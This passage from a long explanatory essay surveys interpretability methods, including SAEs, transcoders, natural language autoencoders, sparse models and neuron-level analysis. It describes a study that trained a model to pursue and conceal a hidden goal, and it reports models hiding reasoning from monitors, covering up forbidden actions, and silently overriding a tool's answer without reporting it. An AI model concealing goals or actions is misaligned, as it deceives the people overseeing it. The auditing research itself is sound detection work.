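Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the transcoder reaches its results in the same way as the model. To test this, the team made the same change in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The differences then grew from layer to layer, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. In another test, the graph's estimates of how much one latent influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured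 effects of removing the first latent. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but researchers still have to check each hypothesis in the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues had several reasons to continue despite these faults. Reconstruction and the interpretability of the latents had improved with scale, and transcoders did much better than individual neurons on all their measures, though Anthropic reopened that comparison when it later returned to neurons. The rest of their procedure also works with simpler transcoders or even with neurons, and they thought it likely that somebody would invent something better than the cross-layer transcoder. They attributed the faults to the implementation and the method, and a researcher could replace the dictionary and still try to trace a model's computation.

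Anthropic's researchers also judged the method by a different standard from DeepMind's. Lindsey and colleagues compared it to a microscope, whose usefulness depends on the discoveries people make with it, and thought qualitative investigations were the best way to judge it. The planned rhyme is a success by this standard and a promising start by DeepMind's, since explaining a couplet does not yet help anyone make a model safer.

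### A game of finding the hidden goal

Anthropic had little evidence to counter DeepMind's results on detecting known concepts. Trenton Bricken and other Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage in detecting biology misuse in 2024, but that was one fairly distinct subject, whereas DeepMind had tested many kinds of harmful requests.

Anthropic's auditing game was a better test of the original hope for SAEs, because the investigators didn't know what they were looking for. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. The model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, pursued whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. (A reward model is a second model that grades a language model's answers during training, in place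 of human judges.)

The researchers had produced this goal in two stages. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, from a liking for recipes with chocolate to a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an investigator had to find the single motive behind the odd behaviour.

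Three of the four teams found the goal. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and between them used SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find the goal.

The obvious objection is that the training data revealed the model's goal. Any team could find the documents about the Oxford study, and no real developer could count on such a clear written record of a model's hidden motive. SAEs benefited from those documents too. In a later Anthropic study, AI agents acting as the investigators could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with one whose training data did not include the invented documents. The successful SAE may have been little more than an elaborate way to search for incriminating text.

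This is a serious problem for the idea of a dictionary that would include even goals nobody had thought of. An SAE learns its entries from its training activations, so it may not have an entry for a concept that rarely occurs in them. This is partly a problem with the implementation, since a developer can train an SAE on all of a model's training data. But that may not be enough if a goal is rare in the data, or if the model learned it by combining information from many documents that never state it.

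### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a rerun of the game with a new method and stricter conditions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.) tested whether an investigator could read the goal from the model's activations without the training data. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, had also led the study of SAE probes on 113 datasets and was now at Anthropic.

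A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same basic task as an SAE, which is to compress an activation vector and then rebuild it. An SAE compresses the vector into a few active latents, and an NLA compresses it into a written description. One part, the activation verbaliser, takes an activation $h$ and produces a text $z$ of up to a few hundred tokens. The other part, the activation reconstructor (AR), receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Both begin as copies of the model under study, and training adjusts them to make the average of

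$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it produces descriptions of an activation, and training makes it more likely to produce descriptions like those that led to accurate reconstructions.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into nonsense while reconstruction improved. The researchers avoided this by first training both parts on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation, and by penalising the verbaliser for changing its style of output too much. They measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a method that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. This was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries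 and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

The verbaliser could still have developed a private code, in which ordinary words carried hidden information for the reconstructor. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and reordered their points. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text.

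NLAs do not need the core assumption behind SAEs, that an activation is a sum of directions drawn from a fixed list of concepts, so they could work even if the strong linear representation hypothesis is false. Like SAEs, they don't require anyone to choose a concept in advance. They do assume that language can express what matters in an activation and that the verbaliser's descriptions are faithful enough to use.

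In the new game, the investigators were AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not mention the Oxford study. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

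SAEs did not reliably improve the success rate in any version of the game. They had latents for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of biased reward models, which connects the quirks. This negative result comes from Anthropic itself and concerns discovery, the use of SAEs that DeepMind's comparisons had mostly not tested.

The NLA's success is also modest. An investigator that fails at least 85% of the time can't show that a model has no hidden goal. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so it inherited some knowledge of the invented study, which was absent from its own training data. A developer could do the same with a real model, so the advantage is legitimate. The result also depended on the layer, because NLAs that the team trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. When agents could search the data from the first stage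 of the model's training, which included the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and adding an NLA didn't help.

The descriptions also contain false details. For the rhyming couplet, the NLA produced a phrase about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several tokens. But they could check only claims about the text the model had received. Claims about the model's reasoning may be wrong in the same way and are much harder to check.

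Anthropic still found practical uses for NLAs before releasing new models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to that language long before the answer began, often before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. This case comes much closer than the couplet to meeting DeepMind's standard, because the descriptions helped developers trace a real fault to its source.

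In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and gone back to it. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which showed that latents for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem and that the model gave more weight to its own earlier answer than to the tool's. They were now using dictionary learning to test a hypothesis that came from a newer method.

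### Dictionary learning in 2026

Anthropic also kept working on the dictionaries themselves. The May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, its series of short research notes, dealt with a weakness in how researchers interpret latents. Two transcoder latents responded to text about the colour green. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second latent turned out to concern the colour codes used on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed that latent, the model gave the code for blue.

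The usual descriptions, based on the passages that activate a latent most strongly, had not distinguished the two. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner therefore looked at which later latents each one was connected to, giving more weight to connections between latents that tend to be active together. They tested the idea on 10 groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents by how likely they were to have that effect. A score of 0 would mean that it always ranked the right latent first, and guessing would average 0.5. It scored 0.457 with the activating passages alone, 0.381 when also given the connections, and 0.355 when given information about the words each latent promotes as well.

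This is a small test on groups the researchers chose because they were confusing. The first score is still worrying, because in these groups the activating passages were barely better than guessing as a guide to what a latent does. The improvement suggests that part of the problem is how researchers describe latents, which they can change without changing the dictionary.

A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June described SAEs as "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Researchers usually start with a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look for latents active in it. They can then use those latents as probes on other conversations or include them in attribution graphs. But a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of latent activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words.

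Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried to reduce this clutter by averaging the activations over a whole message and training an SAE on the averages. In one example, a model claimed that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The most active latents in an ordinary SAE were about numbers and arithmetic, while the most active latent in the new SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the new latents the better full description of a message 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out the right message from a set of ten (74% success, against 95% for the ordinary latents), because averaging removes exact words and phrases.

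Other work at Anthropic did not use a dictionary. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version of the Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*. The lens uses a single linear transformation at each layer to show the concepts a model represents there.

### The change of priorities

Lindsey announced a broader change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). Anthropic's interpretability team had historically concentrated on a long-term agenda of fully understanding how models work by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year it had shifted towards research it expected to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focused on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in writing and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

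Lindsey attributes the shift mainly to what safety work now needs. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, which its outputs may not show.

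Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, when it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The two groups' work was already connected. Callum McDougall is an author of both that post and *Circuit Tracing*, and when Nanda presented the new strategy, the first case study he described as influential was Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the end of 2026, both teams were using SAEs as one tool among several, prioritizing problems in current models, and still trying to understand models from the inside.

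DeepMind and Anthropic still differ over SAEs, but only in degree. DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing improvements to them in early 2025, whereas Anthropic kept looking for better dictionaries and better ways to read them, even after its own auditing game gave it reason to doubt that SAEs would find a hidden goal.

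## Replacing the method while keeping the aim of full understanding

Some researchers who accept that SAEs fell short have kept full understanding of a network as their main aim, unlike the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They think the problem is the method. Some have replaced SAEs with methods that work on a model's weights instead of its activations. Others have gone back to studying single neurons, which much of the field had given up on before SAEs became popular.

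### Training models with few connections

Researchers use SAEs to try to untangle the activations of a finished model. Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to train models that would be less tangled from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) describes their small transformers, in which nearly all the weights are zero. A zero weight is equivalent to no connection, so each neuron has only a few incoming and outgoing connections.

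The researchers enforce this by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training update and setting the rest to zero. The number of weights they keep falls gradually during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

This makes a computation easier to trace because far fewer paths lead to each neuron. Suppose every layer has 100 neurons. In an ordinary network, each neuron takes input from all 100 neurons in the previous layer, so 10,000 paths reach it from two layers back and a million from three layers back. If each neuron has only three incoming connections, those numbers fall to 9 and 27.

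A shortage of connections also makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. A concept held in one neuron takes one connection to write and another to read, while a concept spread over ten neurons takes 20.

To find circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, each with a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it with every other node fixed at its average value. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one early neuron is active on any quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the place where the model has to choose the closing mark. The sparse models'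 circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of similar ability, partly because today's chips gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix. Companies are therefore unlikely to build commercial models this way. The team also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Because of these limits, the researchers also tried, with preliminary results, to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones through "bridges", learned maps that translate between the two models' activations.

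### Splitting the weights into parts

Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and colleagues kept the ordinary model but split its weights instead of its activations, which SAEs split. Activations differ for every input, while the weights that produce them stay the same. The group presented the first version of this method, parameter decomposition, in January 2025. In June, the interpretability company Goodfire published a version that needs less compute, in Bushnaq and colleagues' *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*.

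The newer version writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}.$$

Each component measures how far the input lies along one direction, $v_c$, and writes that amount along another direction, $u_c$. There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so the method looks for a split in which as few components as possible matter for any one input. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

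$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

We can call the two parts A and B. For the input (3, 3), A gives (6, 0) and B gives (0, 0), so removing B would not change the output. For (3, −3), A gives (0, 0) and B gives (0, 6). Splitting $W$ into its left and right columns also produces parts that add up to $W$, but both parts contribute to the output for both inputs. If most of the data looks like these two inputs, A and B are the better description, because the layer uses them one at a time.

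A real model has far too many possible splits to compare by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train a small helper network to estimate the importance $g_c(x)$ of each component for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then run the model with each component multiplied by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \bigl(1 - g_c(x)\bigr)\, r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 stays at full strength. A component with importance 0 comes in at a random strength, so the output can match the original model's only if that component really makes no difference. Training rewards a close match, low total importance, and components that add up to the original weights.

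One attraction over SAEs is that the components describe what the model does to its activations, not just what the activations contain. Another is that they have to add up to the whole matrix, so little of the model can be left in an error term. But the method has its own core assumption, that a model uses only a few simple pieces of its weights to handle each input. The two 2025 papers tested this on toy networks whose workings the researchers mostly knew beforehand. That was a sensible start because they could check the answers, but the results are weak evidence about a model with billions of weights.

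### Gao's case for full understanding

In December 2025, the same month Nanda's team published its pragmatic vision, Gao defended the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay rather than a statement of OpenAI's position. The first of its two main reasons is that a model's behaviour often isn't enough to determine what is going on inside it, for example whether it is scheming. Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing values here and there, which yields a few clues per experiment and can mislead, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which shows the programmer all at once which assumptions were wrong.

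The other reason is that future systems will probably differ a great deal from today's. A developer who knows why an alignment technique works has a better chance of judging whether it will keep working, or at least of getting some warning before it fails.

Gao argues that full understanding is within reach by comparing recent results with work from 2022. In that earlier work, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it left the MLP layers unexplained. With weight-sparse models, Gao's team can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result fully in a day.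 Gao's team also used a slightly stricter test. They switched off the rest of the model by setting it to its average over all the training text, whereas Wang and colleagues used an average over the task.

Gao concedes that the comparison is uneven, because Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, while the OpenAI team trained new ones to be easy to explain. Gao's more serious concession is that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. An account of the whole model would have to cover the harder ones too.

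Gao proposes an interpretable GPT-1, the 2018 model with about 117 million parameters, as the next goal. Researchers could use what they learned from it to build an interpretable GPT-2, and might find patterns that recur in larger models. Gao also counts Anthropic's circuit tracing as ambitious work, though it gives up some rigour to work on commercial models. He thinks the field already has usable measures of progress. He admits that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the payoff would be large enough to justify trying.

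A commenter on the essay asked what "full understanding" could mean. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, the commenter considered it out of reach, because the model has absorbed far more detail about the world than a person can hold. If the person can take time to look things up, they still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would change the answer. If a well-supported approximate answer is enough, the commenter saw little difference between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability. The commenter objected more to the aim than to the research Gao described, most of which they liked and wanted to continue.

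Another commenter gave a reason to pursue full understanding even if it is never fully achieved. Relying on a partial tool, such as a probe for deception, encourages deception that the tool misses, at least if training uses the tool's output. A deeper account of the mechanism might be harder to evade and would show the developer what to repair. This commenter called an approach promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Someone who expects transformative AI much sooner could accept this argument and still work on something else.

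The failure of any single method doesn't refute Gao's position, because researchers can always try another. The case for it therefore depends on what the replacement methods achieve. By late 2025, they had produced very clear circuits for simple tasks in small, specially trained models. A year later, the most encouraging result for the aim of full understanding came from the oldest method.

### How researchers gave up on neurons

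Before dictionary learning, researchers trying to understand a network mostly looked at its neurons. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI described many readable neurons in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014. They also described some that seemed to make no sense, the best known of which responds to both cats and cars. In one circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into a group of neurons for dogs, and they called this apparent hiding of one concept among others "superposition".

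The results for language models looked worse. In 2023, Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on passages that strongly activated it. A model given only that explanation then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of various passages. The score measured how closely the predictions followed the real activations. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7, the level at which an explanation accounts for about half the variation in a neuron's activation.

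Human raters did no better on another model. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored neurons in their small language model on a rubric that went up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. They concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, and turned to dictionary learning.

A low score could have come from any of four faults, and the score alone could not distinguish them. GPT-4 might have written a poor explanation of a neuron that had a coherent role. The explanation might have been good but the prediction based on it poor. Describing neurons by the text that activates them might have been a mistake. Or the neurons might have had no coherent role, as the superposition hypothesis suggested. Only the last of these is a reason to stop studying neurons.

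### Neurons and SAEs on the same test

Arora and colleagues found that an earlier comparison between neurons and SAEs had been unfair to neurons. They used a standard test of grammar, in which a model has to choose the verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked the components of Llama 3.1 8B by their influence on this choice. Then they kept the top few, fixed the others at their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference survived:

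$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, measured by the difference between their logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities). If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0.5 with every component averaged out, and 3.8 with only the circuit working normally, the faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or about 0.94. Arora and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest, to check that the circuit left out nothing important.

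Earlier work had represented neurons by the output of the MLP layer, a vector in which each number mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, one step earlier, and found circuits about 100 times smaller. The model applies a nonlinear function to each activation separately, which creates pressure during training for concepts to align with single neurons, but not with single numbers in the output.

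SAEs still had a small lead after this change, but it disappeared when the researchers also replaced their method of estimating influence, which is noisy in deep models, with a more accurate one. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results, and neuron circuits were as small as those made from SAE latents. The researchers also reproduced Anthropic's Dallas example. They found small groups of neurons that handle steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by altering these neurons.

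Kantamneni and Engels had found a similar mistake in work on probes, where SAEs looked better than the alternative until somebody built the alternative properly. The comparison is also the most solid part of the case for neurons, because it tested both kinds of unit in the same way on the same model. But the test measures how many units a circuit needs, and a circuit of 200 neurons could be small and faithful even if nobody could describe the neurons in it.

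### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) is about whether people can describe neurons. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped discover the original problem and by his own account left interpretability "pessimistic", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. He now thinks that most neurons have one main job, and that he and others had misread the famous exceptions.

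Cammarata says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both a cat's face and a car seen at an angle. This explanation also fits cases beyond cats and cars, which matters because explanations are easy to invent after the fact. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

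He also went back to the car feature that had seemed to be stored among dog neurons. If the network had stored it there, some later neuron should have recovered it from the combination, but he found none that did. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had been the worst, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The researchers of 2020 were right that the original network's late layers were messy, but they attributed this to a general tendency of neural networks. Cammarata attributes it to the network's architecture and says weak tools made the layers look even messier than they were.

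He attributes most of the remaining oddities in language models to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new functions from related earlier ones as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated.

### What Anthropic's fellows found

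A few weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined what a neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what activates it. An MLP neuron always writes along one fixed direction in the residual stream, and its activation determines only the strength and sign. Two inputs with nothing obvious in common may therefore activate a neuron because both require the same contribution.

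One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" on a prompt about password cracking, for the tool John the Ripper, and on a prompt about the New Testament, for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read what neurons add, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

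They also tested two common objections to studying neurons. One was that each layer might represent concepts in its own way, but when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. The other was that facts are spread over many neurons. They did usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still read how the model recalled it.

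The "John" neuron also shows how much the definition matters. It has one function if defined by its output but at least two if defined by its input, so an investigator who saw only that it was active could not tell whether a conversation was about the Bible or about breaking into computers.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same two researchers tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs also did worse than trained classifiers in Google DeepMind's tests. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them avoids the considerable compute needed to train an SAE.

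### Why 1.7% and 90% do not measure the same thing

The essay attracted wide attention mainly because of its numbers. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main job, that another 7% or so have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model that Bills and colleagues had studied, have one main meaning.

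| Figure | Model | Unit | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | An automatic explanation predicts activations with a score above 0.7 |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | The neuron has one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Pole of a neuron | The pole has one main job, perhaps with related offshoots |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the essay in a blog post, calls it a solid contribution but points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% was not a like-for-like improvement. One difference is the unit being counted. A neuron in Qwen3-32B can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so it has two poles. If 90 of the 100 poles in 50 neurons are clean, as few as 40 neurons (80%) could be clean at both poles. Even those neurons may serve one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative.

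The standard of success differs even more. In 2023, an explanation had to predict a neuron's activation token by token. The 2026 standard counts a neuron as having one job if the people and AI tools examining it judge that it does mostly one kind of thing. A neuron that responds only to sarcasm could fail the 2023 test because the predicting model was bad at detecting sarcasm. A neuron could also pass the 2026 test with a description too vague to predict its activations.

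The answer also depends on how weak an activation the researcher counts. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to people around him and to hats with his slogan. Cammarata says that when he looks closely at only strong activations, about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are fairly small. He warns against relying on any single score, and says he kept a number in the essay only because early readers felt lost without one.

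The 1.7% and 70% figures are both for GPT-2 XL. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. But the tools and the standard both changed, and we can't tell how much each contributed until someone scores the new descriptions by the old method.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to doing this, though for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random passage with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a random passage will seldom resemble the ones that activate a particular neuron.

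A harder test was to switch a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back the activations that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair. The result covers only strong activations, and the team's reason for concentrating on those is that they do most of the work. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers, the loss rose by only 2.9%. (The model is a mixture of experts, which means that it sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks.)

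That figure came from a single model. A group new to the debate, writing as inneratom-ai, ran the same kind of test on 23 open models and reported the results in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (November 2026). They allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with model size in all four families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models they tested.

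When inneratom-ai applied Goodfire's rule to the model Goodfire had used, and also counted a part of the network that Goodfire had left untouched, about 18% of the active neurons remained, compared with Goodfire's 7.8%. By these counts, a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model produces one token would have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if every one of them had a clear description. The results don't show that the neurons are hard to read, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% claim itself.

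### Nanda's objections

In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda calls the work in Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata had partly anticipated this. He accepts that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing, but thinks this matters little. He cares about why several things share a neuron. An investigator can work out the connection and use it if the model treats those things as similar. But if the model packed them together only because they rarely occur at the same time, there is no connection to find, and somebody has to untangle the network first.

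Tigges and colleagues moved further towards Nanda's position. They switched from checking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike to grouping its activations by their role in the model's circuits. Most neurons had one such role, or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. Their claim that a neuron's important activations fall into a few describable groups is weaker but better supported than the one the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

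Nanda's other criticism, which the Hindustan Times reported, is that people may understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee that they understand everything. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects combines with a neuron for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. Correctly labeling both neurons would not reveal the plan.

Cammarata responds to problems of this kind by suggesting that a full map may be easier to make than a partial one. Each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, though he calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative". If he is right, researchers would find the pointed-object plan by following connections between neurons. But they would have to examine combinations of neurons, which grow in number much faster than the neurons themselves. Jacob Hilton of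 the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). That could be true even if 90% of neurons have one main job, because knowing each neuron's job would still leave most combinations unexplained.

### A method dropped too early, and the assumption behind its successor

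In 2023 many researchers took the poor scores of neurons as evidence that neurons were the wrong unit, because networks store concepts in superposition. If the work of 2026 is broadly right, much of the trouble came from how they had studied neurons. The automatic explanations were weak, the descriptions covered what activates a neuron but not what it writes, and the comparison with SAEs used the wrong vector. In terms of the four levels, the researchers had counted faults of implementation and method against a core assumption.

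Dictionary learning then inherited the opposite assumption, that neurons were unreadable, and this was part of why researchers spent years and a great deal of compute on SAEs. When SAEs also disappointed, the obvious things to blame were their training, their size, or the whole idea of understanding models from the inside, and few people asked whether the model had needed untangling.

This history partly supports Gao's side of the argument, because a failure that looked fundamental was at least partly a failure of tools. That doesn't mean every failure will turn out the same way. The tools that made the difference included AI agents able to run experiments on thousands of neurons. Nobody had these in 2023, so it was not unreasonable for a researcher then to move on to another method. The evidence is also recent, and much of it comes from Goodfire, a company whose business is interpretability.

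Readable neurons also don't remove superposition from every part of a model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in all, and they all write to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions. With 112 neurons per dimension, their directions have to overlap. An SAE trained on the residual stream would still have overlapping features to separate even if every neuron represented exactly one feature.

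## The case that the failures count against the whole agenda

Gao, Cammarata and the developers of parameter decomposition all responded to disappointing methods by proposing better ones. A sceptic can object that the field has done this many times before, and that if techniques with little in common except their aim keep falling short, the aim may be at fault. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) made this case against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by finding the neurons and circuits responsible for it. The essay appeared two months after Google DeepMind's team announced its decision on SAEs. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and had criticised the field for years.

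### Five techniques that faded

Critics' evidence begins in 2015 with feature visualisation, which researchers used to find out what activates each neuron in an image model. Some neurons seemed to respond to recognisable things, such as whiskers. Others were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, and many of the images the method produced were too strange to interpret unless researchers picked out the best ones.

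Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a model's decision. They looked convincing too, but they hardly changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values, so they could not have been showing what the model had learned.

In 2021, researchers studying BERT, a language model from Google, found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron. The pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. Two years later, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task. The team found components that seemed responsible, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The fifth technique is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), for which Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the harmful-requests result. They call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent".

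The newsletter version of their essay opens with the statement that DeepMind was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability. The version published on the AI Frontiers website correctly refers to sparse autoencoders instead. The difference matters because the team had kept its agenda.

### Complexity and compression

Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute the five failures to the complexity of language models, not to bad luck. They argue that a language model is a complex system, with a huge number of parts, many weak interactions between them, and overall properties that a few of the parts alone would not have. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level than the individual parts. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

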